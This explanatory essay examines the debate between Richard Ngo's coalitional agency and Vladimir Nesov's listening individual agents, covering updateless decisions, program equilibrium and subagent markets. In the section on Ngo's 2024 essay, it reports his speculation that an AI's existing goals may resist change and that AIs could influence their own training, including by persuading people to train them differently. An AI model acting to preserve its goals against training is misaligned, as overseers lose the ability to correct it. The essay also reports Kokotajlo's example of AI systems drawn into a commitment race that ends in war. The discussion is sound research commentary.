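# Coalitional and individual agency: whether a composite agent must be built out of agents

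## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Coalitional agency is the proposal that an agent (roughly, anything that acts on beliefs and goals) consists of smaller agents that partly cooperate and partly compete, and that those agents consist of still smaller ones. Richard Ngo put it forward in an online post on 21 March 2025. He had worked at DeepMind on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and at OpenAI on governance. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now works independently and is particularly interested in how subagents come together into robust larger agents.

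The proposal belongs to the theory of agency, which draws on economics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind to look for what all goal-pursuing things have in common. Ngo wants a theory that holds at every scale, from a part of someone's mind to a country, so he prefers the term "coalitional" to "hierarchical". He pointed out that a theory with three layers that do different jobs is hierarchical but doesn't look the same at smaller scales. Coalitions tend to look the same because they usually split into smaller coalitions, as when a civilisation divides into countries and the countries into provinces.

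Two days after the post appeared, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on decision theory, objected in the comments. Ngo replied, and Nesov answered him. The exchange is about five hundred words long, and neither claimed to have a finished theory.

### The exchange

Nesov wrote on 23 March that coalitional agency looked like "an unnecessary constraint on design of a composite agent". Nesov argued that an individual agent can choose to listen to other agents and behave as their coalition would endorse, which makes it composite in effect "without being composite 'by construction'". Because the agent chooses whom to listen to, it can take on whatever constraints it cares about. A theory therefore needn't include any constraints in its definition of an agent, and an agent could be "as vague as a 'computation' or a program".

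Ngo answered that this felt to him like saying "companies are an unnecessary abstraction in economic theory" because individuals could each make separate contracts with one another. He argued that the company is a very useful abstraction because people can discuss a single HR policy instead of what each employee has promised every other employee, and then notice things like "political battles over what the HR policies are". He added that anyone who talks about individual rationality has already implicitly decided which coalitions to count as individuals.

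Nesov replied that "you wouldn't want to define individuals as companies", or hold that only companies can have agency, though he did not dispute that companies are useful. He suggested that individual agency might already provide whatever Ngo hoped to get from coalitional agency. He admitted that he had no worked-out argument for this, "mostly an intuition" that listening to computations would be the more flexible notion.

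The two agree that composite agents exist. Ngo also grants that, in principle, agents could listen to each other in any pattern, but he expects realistic agents to form clusters whose members all listen to each other. He expects this partly because clustering is efficient (animals' bodies, for example, are made of clustered cells) and partly because saying what counts as one agent already means drawing a line around a cluster. So they can't be disagreeing about whether individuals are able to listen to each other. We need a few terms to explain what they do disagree about.

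### Agents and what goes on between them

An *agent* here is a system whose behaviour we can explain by its beliefs and goals. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. The umbrella opens because she presses the button, and we can explain that without giving it beliefs or goals. Ngo would also require an agent's parts to be agents, while Nesov would require less than this definition does, since many programs have nothing one would call a goal. Whether the definition should say more is part of their dispute, so we leave that question open here.

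A *subagent* is a part of an agent that can itself be described as having beliefs and goals. For example, when a man lies awake at midnight with an unfinished tax return, one part of him expects a fine and wants to get up, while another expects that tomorrow will do and wants to sleep. Ngo takes such talk quite literally. He suggested that extreme morality in a person can be seen as one subagent seizing control and overriding the others. He sees something similar in groups, where a cascade of preferences can carry everybody past what most of them, or even any of them, would have wanted alone. He also holds that many important subagents are so sophisticated that describing one would require describing a whole human being. The tax example doesn't establish this strong claim, because we could just as well say that the man is a single agent with two wishes.

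The standard picture of a rational agent has no room for such parts. An *expected utility maximiser* gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the quantity it maximises is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. Suppose the woman with the umbrella gives 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 8 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and taking it is worth 8, so she takes it. At a 10% chance of rain, leaving it is worth 9, and it stays in the hall. She has one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, and if there are factions inside her they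 make no difference to the sum. Ngo calls this the received view in many fields, and much of his post is a complaint about what happens when several such maximisers try to become one.

When several agents have to make one choice, they need a *decision procedure*, a rule that turns their separate inputs into a single result. A family's vote on which film to watch is an example. Ngo concedes that the participants have beliefs and goals, while the procedure only processes these into a decision. This is awkward for him because, if an agent is something with beliefs and goals and a coalition is a set of agents plus a procedure, he has to explain where the coalition's own beliefs and goals come from. His theory includes a suggested answer.

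A procedure is *incentive-compatible* when each participant does best by reporting honestly and following the rules. Suppose three flatmates agree to set the heating to the average of the temperatures they ask for. Two of them want 18 degrees and ask for 18. The other wants 21. If she asks for 21, the flat will be at 19, but if she asks for 27, it will be at 21. Averaging rewards her for lying, so it is not incentive-compatible. If they take the middle request instead, she gets 18 whether she asks for 21 or 27, and has no reason to exaggerate. Taking the middle request is incentive-compatible for people like these flatmates, who each have a favourite temperature and like the flat less the further it is from that.

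Ngo's favourite example is "I cut, you choose", the old method for sharing a cake, though it is slightly less tidy than he makes it sound. A girl who has no idea what her brother likes does best to cut two pieces that she values equally, since she may end up with either. If she knows that he only cares about the icing, she can cut a small piece with a bit more than half the icing on it, let him take that, and keep most of the cake. So the method encourages fair cutting when people don't know each other's preferences well, which is perhaps the usual situation, but not always when they do.

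The last term is the *Pareto frontier*. An outcome is on the frontier if nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Two children who each prefer the sandwich in the other's lunchbox are off the frontier until they swap. An outcome on the frontier can still be unfair, as when one child grabs both sandwiches and would mind giving up either. Being on the frontier also has little to do with trust. A group may well accept a procedure that sometimes wastes a sandwich if the only way to waste nothing is to put one child in charge of all the lunches. Several objections to Ngo depend on how much weight to give reaching the frontier and how much to give honest dealing when a group can't have both.

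### A committee, and a woman with three advisers

Nesov's phrase "by construction" is easiest to grasp from a single case told two ways.

A rich man dies and leaves money for the town library. In one version, his will sets up a committee of a teacher, an accountant and a builder, who vote on how to spend it. In the other, he leaves the money to his niece Ruth, who knows little about libraries. Before any question of spending comes up, she resolves to do whatever the teacher, the accountant and the builder would decide together. The first decision is between building a reading room and paying off the library's debts. The teacher and the builder favour the reading room and the accountant favours paying the debts, so the town gets a reading room in both versions.

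The committee is composite by construction, because it is defined by having members who vote and would not exist without them. Ruth is composite only in effect, since she existed before she made her resolution and would still exist if she dropped it. Even so, predicting what she'll do with the money requires knowing what the three advisers think, and someone who saw only the library's accounts could not tell which version of the story was true.

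The two arrangements differ in ways that the accounts don't show. The committee story has three agents and a rule, while Ruth's has four agents and a resolution that she made for her own reasons. She trusts these three advisers and would never have picked her cousin. Her advisers need never meet, or even know that she is heeding them. She could even replace the accountant with her late uncle by asking herself what he would have said, whereas a committee cannot have a dead man as a member. Nesov explicitly allows for this, since the agents that an individual listens to may be hypothetical. However, the committee's members hold their votes whatever Ruth thinks, while her advisers have influence only as long as she keeps her resolution. How serious a weakness that is depends on how firmly she can bind herself.

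The case is hard to judge because each side can redescribe the other's version in its own terms. Nesov could say that the committee is just three individuals who have each resolved to go along with the vote. Ngo could say that Ruth is already a coalition and that her resolution is a deal her subagents struck. Neither description changes what happens to the library, so any real disagreement here must be about something other than what the committee and Ruth will do in cases like this one.

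### Three questions in one exchange

There are in fact three things that the disagreement could be about, and the comments slide from one to another:

1. What should the word "agent" mean?
2. How should somebody who wants a composite agent design it?
3. Which unit, the individual or the group, gives the more useful explanations?

Nesov begins with design, saying that coalitional agency constrains it unnecessarily. By the end of the same paragraph he has moved to the meaning of "agent", suggesting that an agent could be any program at all. Ngo's example of companies is about explanation. The HR policy is easier to understand at the level of the firm, but that doesn't show that a person is a kind of firm, and it doesn't help anyone founding a new organisation. Nesov then returns to meaning, replying that one wouldn't define individuals as companies. That is surely right, but an economist could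 agree and still think economics hopeless without the concept of a company.

Ngo's remark about clusters addresses Nesov's question of meaning, and it is probably the better of his two points. If picking out an individual already involves drawing a line around a cluster, then Nesov's "individual agent" is not the neutral starting point it appears to be. But the remark also needs the premise that the things inside the line are agents, not merely parts. An animal is a cluster of cells, but it is a coalition in Ngo's sense only if the cells, or some larger parts of the animal, have beliefs and goals of their own.

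Some of the confusion starts in Ngo's post, where he writes that we should "think of" agents as composed of subagents. This could be a definition, which a single agent without subagents would refute, or advice about modelling, which just wouldn't help much with such an agent. Nesov seems to have read it as a definition. In his reply, Ngo writes about a useful unit of analysis, which fits better with reading it as advice.

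The three questions can have different answers. Someone might hold that Ruth and the committee are equally agents, that the dead man would have been wiser to set up the committee because one person is easier to bribe than three, and that a historian of the library should write about the teacher, the accountant and the builder and how they got on. That person would consistently side with Nesov about the word and be closer to Ngo on the rest. Different evidence also bears on each answer. It counts against a proposed meaning if it excludes clear cases of agents or includes clear cases of non-agents, and against a design if the composite breaks down once its members start to lie or leave. An explanation in terms of the group is justified only if it predicts something that an account of the individuals misses or can predict only with far more work.

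The next sections test both views against all three questions. They begin with Nesov's view, most of which depends on what he means by "listening."

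## An individual agent that listens to other computations

Nesov defined "listening" in a parenthesis in his first comment. An agent listens to a computation if it chooses the computation for reasons other than its output, commits to using the output in a particular way before knowing it, and keeps that commitment whatever the output is. A computation can be any definite way of getting from a question to an answer, such as a sum, a vote or an accountant's way of thinking about debts. For example, Ruth, who inherited the library money, picks her three advisers because she trusts them, resolves to spend the money as they would decide together, and builds the reading room they choose even if she was hoping for a car park.

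She mustn't choose her advisers by what they recommend. Suppose she works out that the teacher, the accountant and the builder would all recommend the reading room, so she turns to her cousin and then to her dentist, who favours car parks. She can truthfully say that she followed advice, but if the dentist had also preferred a reading room, she would have asked the plumber next, and the town would still have got its car park.

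We can write a listener's action as *a* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the output and *f* is her rule for using it. Ruth has to choose both *f* and the source of *x* before she knows *x*. If she can swap the source afterwards, her action no longer depends on *x*, and someone who knows the advisers well can't predict what she'll do.

The rule *f* still leaves her a good deal of control. She could decide to follow the advisers on any sum up to £50,000, or to let them choose the building but not the architect. But she can't add exceptions after hearing their answer. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of listening, since most people who ask for advice keep the right to ignore it.

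### Constraints by choice

Nesov argues that an individual who cares about a condition proposed for composite agents, such as that no member should gain by lying, can meet it by choosing what to listen to. If Ruth worries about advisers exaggerating how much the library needs, she can ask each for a figure and resolve to spend the middle one. If she wants children to have a say, she can listen to what a hypothetical ten-year-old would ask for. She can even listen to a committee exactly like the one in the other version of the will, assuming she can find out what it would decide, and then her spending will meet every condition that the committee's spending meets.

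An individual agent can also listen to things that aren't agents. A sailor who leaves harbour at the time given in a tide table is listening to the table in Nesov's sense, just as he would be listening to an experienced mate if he followed the mate's advice. Ngo has to treat the two cases differently, because only the mate has beliefs and goals. Nesov can describe both with one relation, and can also describe combinations, such as a mate who consults the table. Nesov had this flexibility in mind when he suggested that an agent could be as vague as a program.

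This is quite a strong argument about the meaning of "agent". If Ruth and the committee can spend the money identically, then having agents for parts isn't what makes somebody behave like a composite. The argument is weaker as design advice, because it covers only the constraints that the listener cares about. The dead man may want to keep the money away from Ruth's friends when Ruth doesn't mind their having some. He can write that condition into a committee's rules, but he can't make her choose it. Even if she did choose it, her own resolution might not bind her.

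The argument also doesn't fully support Nesov's conclusion. An agent can listen to any program, including programs that can't listen themselves. A program that prints today's date, for example, doesn't choose anything for a reason or keep any commitments. Nesov may intend something looser, since he also wrote about analysing things that "are not necessarily agents" by asking which computations influence them. The date printer qualifies on that reading, but so does nearly everything else, so we would need another word for things like Ruth.

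### Small programs between large agents

In other comments Nesov focuses more on several agents listening to the same computation. He calls this computation a contract, but we'll call it a *shared computation* to avoid confusion with ordinary contracts. If the shared computation is an agent that can reason about its listeners, he calls it an *adjudicator*.

For example, two sisters who aren't on speaking terms, Anna and Beth, both want to spend Christmas with their mother, who would be miserable if they both came and more miserable if neither did. Each could follow a rule, such as taking turns, or ask herself what Aunt Margaret, who settled all their childhood quarrels, would tell them to do. Taking turns is a shared computation with no beliefs or goals. The imagined aunt is an adjudicator, because she can consider that Beth has a car and that Anna has already missed two Christmases.

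Nesov argues that an adjudicator can be much simpler than the agents it serves, because it needs only a rough model of them and their surroundings. Two large agents can therefore know the adjudicator perfectly without knowing each other, or even themselves, perfectly. For example, two sisters may both know very well how their Aunt Margaret settles things, even though neither can say what the other will be feeling by December.

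Beth also can't change the verdict by being the one who works it out. Nesov compares this to 23 + 17, which is 40 no matter who does the sum or why, even if they get it wrong. Someone's reasons for running a computation determine whether it influences what happens, but not what its result is. So if Anna goes through the same reasoning two hundred miles away, she should reach the same answer. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the sisters may remember their aunt differently, whereas they are unlikely to disagree about 23 + 17.

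Nesov's everyday examples of computations that people listen to are laws, social norms and moral principles. Each influences only part of a person's behaviour. The rule about which side of the road to drive on doesn't determine where people drive, but it influences millions of strangers in the same way, and each can rely on it without knowing anything about the oncoming driver. Nesov expects agents to collect many such computations and give each influence over some narrow matter.

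### Deciding for every situation in advance

A shared computation has to work for listeners who know different things. Suppose Beth breaks her leg and Anna doesn't hear about it. If Beth's version of Aunt Margaret takes the leg into account and Anna's doesn't, the two versions may give different verdicts, and the sisters' mother may spend Christmas alone. The aunt would do better to settle beforehand on a policy that covers the possible accidents and that each sister can apply with what she knows.

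This is *updateless* choice: an agent picks a policy for all situations in advance, and keeps to it after learning which situation it is in. Nesov made the idea vivid in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a thought experiment about Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin, which comes up tails, and asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 on tails. You hear about all this only after the toss. Paying now gets you nothing. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

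½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent pays. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends refusing.

A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more everyday version. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, and the ticket loses. Do you owe him the $100? The intuitive answer is yes, though it may matter that you and Bob will still be neighbours afterwards.

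Nesov compares the way an updateless policy coordinates the person who sees tails with the person who would have seen heads to the way a law coordinates two strangers. In both cases the parties can't bargain on the spot, so each follows a computation that already accounts for both their situations.

The danger is that an agent might fix a policy before it knows enough to choose a good one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents who care only about consequences can be drawn into racing to do this. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. If one visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other's best response is to swerve. So each wants to throw out the wheel first, and if both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo also imagined two AI systems that resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them. They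 have slightly different ideas of a fair share, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war.

Nesov thinks that agents can avoid such races by following shared computations whose results nobody has worked out yet. Committing first helps one of the drivers because the other will notice and give way. If both have already agreed to let a coin decide who swerves, and nobody has tossed it yet, neither gains by throwing out her steering wheel unless she is willing to break the agreement. But they have to agree to the coin before either throws out her wheel. When somebody else proposed that agents should make only symmetric commitments, a critic replied that this assumes the problem away, because agents could race over whether to accept that restriction. I don't see how Nesov's proposal escapes the same reply, since a shared computation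 can prevent races among agents who already follow it, but a driver can still race to commit to ignoring it.

Other attempts to resolve the problem have also run into difficulties. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, relied on each side refusing to simulate the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

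### Programs that read each other

The nearest thing to a worked-out theory of shared computations is a branch of game theory in which programs play on people's behalf. Its usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, call traditional, the game looks like this:

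| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Defecting gets you more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same goes for the other player, so you both defect and get 1 each when you could have had 3.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) modified the game so that each player submits a program, which can read the text of the other player's program before it moves. Consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium.

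The two players have in effect given control to a single program, as Nesov recommends, and they get something they couldn't get by choosing their moves directly. But they already know how the program will play when they choose it, while Nesov's listener commits herself before knowing the result. They also can't back out, because a computer runs whatever they handed in, whereas Nesov's listener has to hold herself to her commitment.

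The identical-program trick is also very fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explained to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space in one program is enough to break it. Rewording one program as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" also breaks it, even though the logic is the same. Unless people can agree on the wording beforehand, their programs will usually defect against each other, even if everyone wants to cooperate.

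In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for programs whose cooperation doesn't depend on the exact wording of the other program's code. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements. It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they play each other, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

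The two FairBots cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", then it can prove *S*. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The programs are written so that if *A* is provable then *B* is true, and if *B* is provable then *A* is true. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true. The system can prove this by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*". Each FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates, even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages.

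*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since used the proof checker Lean to formalise the theory for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. So agents can coordinate by reasoning about each other without having agreed on a text. That helps Nesov's argument, since Anna and Beth needn't have word-for-word the same Aunt Margaret in mind, provided each can establish what the other's Aunt Margaret will recommend.

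Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) pointed out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. They studied programs that run their opponents instead of proving things about them. A simple one cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it runs the other program and cooperates only if that program does. When two of these meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, until one of them hits its 5% chance and cooperates (after about twenty steps on average). Each earlier program in the chain then cooperates too.

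In games with more than two players, or with more complicated bargains, such programs do much better if they can all read the same sequence of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues proved that they can then reach any outcome in which every player gets more than the others could limit them to. Without the common sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of these outcomes. This result is encouraging for Nesov, because a list of random numbers must be one of the smallest things that several agents could listen to.

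Small programs are also easier to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, even after the researchers replaced names that might have given the strategies away. But those were short scripts, and models would probably not do as well with a person or a government.

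In further experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. The more it could learn, the more cooperation the programs could sustain in equilibrium. In Nesov's hardest case, the parties can't see each other at all.

### Burning a thousand dollars

A sceptical commenter posed this case. Late in our civilisation's history, its regions have drifted so far apart that they can no longer affect one another. You learn that an Omega in a region that split off before you were born will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, but only $1,000 if you don't. If you are a charitable person, should you burn the money?

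If you burn the $1,000, charity gets $1,000,000. If you don't, charity gets $1,000 from Omega and perhaps another $1,000 from you. Someone who considers only what an action causes will keep the money, since burning it can't cause Omega to donate. Nesov would burn it. On his account, you and Omega are both listening to the facts of the arrangement, which include your knowing about it. Anyone who reasons from those facts about what you should do will conclude that you should burn the money. You reach that conclusion and burn it, and Omega reaches the same conclusion and gives the million.

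Nesov adds that you should let the facts influence your decision before you see where they lead. If they had led to the conclusion that you should keep the $1,000, you would have kept it, and Omega would have given you only $1,000. He admits that talk of contracts doesn't help much here and is more useful when the shared computation involves some reasoning. The example also stipulates that you know what would be hard to find out, which is that Omega exists and what it will do.

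The commenter asked how, without that stipulation, anyone could be sure that a "giant messy agent" would do its part, and not just find it funny that you had burned your money. In ordinary dealings you can examine the contract that the other side proposes or the representative they send, but you can't do either with an agent you'll never meet. The commenter thought that even if the agent did hand some power to a small, readable program, judging that program's proposals would be as hard as judging the agent.

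Nesov replied that an agent should follow the shared computation and leave it to the computation to work out who else is following it. The computation has to consider the whole class of agents who might be following it, without investigating any particular one, and perhaps it only needs to consider how many there are. Similarly, a pledge to pay for a village well can take effect once enough villagers have signed, whoever they are.

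For example, suppose followers of a shared program play the prisoner's dilemma against strangers. They can't tell which strangers are also followers, and everyone else defects. Let *q* be the fraction of strangers who are followers. If the program recommends cooperating, a follower gets 3*q* on average. If it recommends defecting, everybody defects and a follower gets 1. So the program should recommend cooperating when *q* is more than a third, and this works without identifying any of the followers.

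But the program does need an accurate estimate of *q*. If it estimates *q* at a half when it is actually a fifth, its followers will cooperate and get 0.6 on average, while the defectors get 1.8. The followers would have got 1 each if they had all defected. Even when the estimate is right, a follower who secretly defects gets 1 + 4*q* instead of 3*q*, so every follower has a reason to leave.

Nesov's reply therefore only partly answers the commenter's question. He is right that you don't need to understand the messy agent in detail, and his point about 23 + 17 explains why the program would recommend the same thing at both ends. But the commenter was asking whether the agent would obey, which you can't learn by studying the program. Making the program responsible for estimating *q* doesn't give it any evidence. Sometimes very little evidence is enough. With the sums in the Omega case, if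 the distant agent would otherwise give $1,000 regardless, burning the money is the better bet as long as the chance that it keeps to the terms is above about one in a thousand. More evenly balanced bargains would need much better evidence, and it is hard to see where that would come from. The commenter found the reply too abstract and didn't pursue the question.

### Choosing what to listen to

Nesov sees his proposal as a return to individual rationality. The question becomes how an agent should choose which computations to listen to when it forms beliefs and makes decisions. He thinks most decision theories leave this step out. He doesn't supply it either, and calls the whole idea "not sufficiently fleshed out". When a critic doubted that shared computations could fix coordination failures in general, Nesov replied that they are a way to describe coordination once agents have established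 it. He agreed that the central question was how agents should establish it.

Program equilibrium doesn't settle it either, because there are too many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that suitable programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the game above that minimum is 1. So 3 each is an equilibrium, but so is an arrangement where you always cooperate and the other player cooperates half the time, which gives you 1.5 and the other player 4. That is still better for you than 1, and the other player prefers it to 3 each. Programs could enforce either deal, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over the other. Barasz and colleagues looked for a best program among those that cooperate by proof, and found that several natural definitions of "best" fail.

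The definition of listening makes the choice harder still. Nesov allows an agent to choose a shared computation for its "abstract properties" but not for what it ends up doing. Ruth chose the accountant because he is careful with money, which is already a prediction about what he will recommend. With no idea what her advisers were likely to say, she would have no more reason to follow them than the tide table, but if she knew exactly what they would say, she would just be choosing a building. Her trust depends on knowing something in between, and Nesov hasn't explained how much of that knowledge she should use or which properties should earn her trust.

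## An agent as a coalition of subagents

Ruth's advisers influence how she spends the library money only because she lets them. Ngo starts instead from parts of an agent that already have influence and would resist losing it. In his 2024 essay *Coalitional agency*, he asks what happens to an agent's goals as the agent becomes more intelligent. He had argued earlier that an AI would make its goals more and more systematic, replacing many particular aims with a few general ones, until it cared only about something simple and, to us, worthless. The essay explores how the AI's existing goals might prevent this.

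An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal, because it is less likely to bring about something it has stopped wanting. But goals can't always stay as they are. Ngo imagines a medieval believer who wants above all to get his soul into heaven, then learns that there are no souls and no heaven. He could drop the goal, or adapt it into one he can still pursue, such as avoiding torture in life. If he kept it unchanged, he would have to base his decisions on increasingly contorted guesses about what to do if God existed after all.

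Ngo makes three assumptions about how an agent balances preserving its goals against systematising them. First, the goals are subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation well enough to protect themselves. Second, the agent also has a drive to systematise its goals, and bargaining between this drive and the goals shapes how they develop. Third, outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

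For example, Joan is a vet who promised herself at nineteen that she would never give up the cello. At forty she likes an orderly life, and it occurs to her that she only plays to relax and that a hot bath would be quicker. She still plays on Tuesday evenings because of the promise. If the surgery offered her overtime on Tuesdays, her goal of playing the cello would be in a weaker bargaining position. If she needed to work every evening to pay the rent, her goals would have no free evenings left to bargain over.

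Ngo himself raises an objection to each assumption. The first is that people still argue about whether AI systems understand their own situation, so it is even more speculative to say that their goals do. He replies that people's inner conflicts are hard to describe in any other way, but he accepts that the assumption gets less plausible as the subagents get smaller. The second objection is that an AI may have no say in how training changes its goals. Ngo expects this to change as AI systems begin to select their own training data, influence their training by choosing what to try and how to think, or persuade people to train them differently.

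It is less clear what would make the agreements binding. Nobody will fine Joan if she sells the cello, and at nineteen she knew too little about being forty to predict whether she would keep her word. Ngo suggests, by symmetry, that if Joan breaks her younger self's promises, she can hardly expect Joan at sixty to keep the ones she makes now. This gives her a reason to want to be someone who keeps such promises, but less reason to keep this one unless her older self will treat the sale as a precedent. Nesov's listener has the same difficulty, since she too has only herself to hold her to her resolution. Ngo has since supervised a project at MATS that treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests.

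If such promises hold, a simple goal can keep its influence over an agent that has become far more sophisticated, because it secured that influence early. Ngo thinks he is an agent of this kind, since he respects the wishes of his younger selves. His other example is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against the benefits of central power ever since. He also expects such bargains to become easier to keep as an agent gains resources, because it can satisfy its past selves with a small share of them. But he worries that an organisation gradually becomes unable to function if everyone has a say in every decision, so a coalition may need clear boundaries between what its subagents control.

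### Why the conflict has to be inside

Ngo's 2025 post goes further and sketches a mechanism. It starts from active inference, a neuroscience theory that describes the brain as a stack of layers. Each layer predicts what the one below will do, and the lower layer sends back the prediction errors. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or act to make it true. On this theory, a goal is a prediction that is harder to revise than to make true by acting. For example, Joan predicts that she will be in bed by eleven, so she turns off the television at a quarter to eleven to make that happen.

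Ngo defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of such beliefs and goals. The more consistency one requires, the smaller the subagents are. A subagent might be Joan's beliefs and goals about her cello under a strict standard, or her whole outlook on politics under a looser one.

Richard Ngo thinks that active inference lacks a way to describe goals that compete strategically inside one agent. He argues that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience will learn to avoid such conflicts or win them. A theory that allows strategy between agents but only cooperation within them therefore treats one level as special, whereas Ngo wants a theory that is *scale-free*, meaning that it holds at every scale. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls it his "inside view" that the principles of agency are scale-free, and concludes that economics,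 sociology and politics can provide evidence about AI.

Much depends on whether goals learn separately. If Joan keeps leaving her cello in the hall, where she can't help noticing it, her musical part may have learnt that this gets her to practise, or she may just be untidy. Ngo finds it clear from human experience that some goals behave strategically, and the fact that people hide biscuits from themselves gives his view some support. But a habit that stuck only because it happened to work can also look strategic.

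### Betting on the boiler

Suppose Joan's anxious part thinks there is a 60% chance that her boiler will break down this winter, while her easygoing part thinks 20%. If she averages their answers, she gets 40%. But if the anxious part reports 100%, the average rises to 60%, which is what it believes. The flatmate in the earlier example exaggerated in the same way when she asked for 27 degrees. The standard method that Ngo criticises gives more weight to confident subagents, so it probably also encourages them to sound more confident than they are.

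Ngo proposes that they trade in a prediction market instead. They buy and sell slips that pay £1 if the boiler breaks down, so the price of a slip serves as a probability. The anxious part thinks a breakdown is 60% likely, so at 40p it expects to gain 20p on each slip, and it should keep buying until the price reaches 60p. If it pretends to be certain and keeps buying at 90p, it expects to lose 30p a slip. The pounds stand for influence over what Joan believes, so a part that is usually right about boilers gets richer and can move the price further next time.

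Subagents can specialise in what they know about, and they can profit from inconsistent prices. If a slip for "breaks down" and a slip for "doesn't break down" cost £1.20 together, a subagent can sell one of each, pay out £1 whatever happens and keep 20p. Selling the slips pushes their combined price back towards £1. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had already modelled a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements in this way.

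However, honest trading is the best strategy only if the traders care about nothing but their winnings. An anxious part that wants a new boiler may be willing to lose a few pounds driving the price up to 80p if that gets Joan to buy one. Once she has, nobody will learn whether the old boiler would have lasted. The market works better for beliefs that Joan isn't about to act on.

### Bidding for Saturday night

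Ngo would choose actions by having whole plans bid for control, rather than by the kind of market used for predictions. Someone who expects a dinner party can profit by predicting any small part of it, such as a shortage of chairs. But holding the party requires the invitations, the shopping and the cooking to happen together, so a single plan has to control the whole evening.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, had used such an auction for a different purpose, to define rationality for agents that can't work out everything that follows from what they know. For example, an agent may have to choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The standard theory recommends calculating the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. An agent that faces many bets of this kind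 can instead learn that they pay about 0.5 on average, and take the 0.6.

Their agent has many *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. In every round the hypotheses make sealed bids. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays what it promised and receives the resulting reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each receives small allowances, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

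Suppose a dinner party is worth 0.7 to Joan and an evening with a book is worth 0.5. Her party-loving part starts with 1 and promises that a party will be worth 0.9. It wins, pays 0.9, gets back 0.7 and has 0.8 left. The following Saturday it can promise at most 0.8, and if it does, it ends up with 0.7. From then on, ignoring the allowances, it can't promise more than a party is worth.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations from time to time and keeping a record:

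record = Σ (reward received − reward promised),

where the sum covers the tests. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis for ever only if this record sinks without limit. They proved that their auction produces such agents, and that if one of the options always guarantees a certain reward and the agent can easily tell which, it learns to get at least that much on average.

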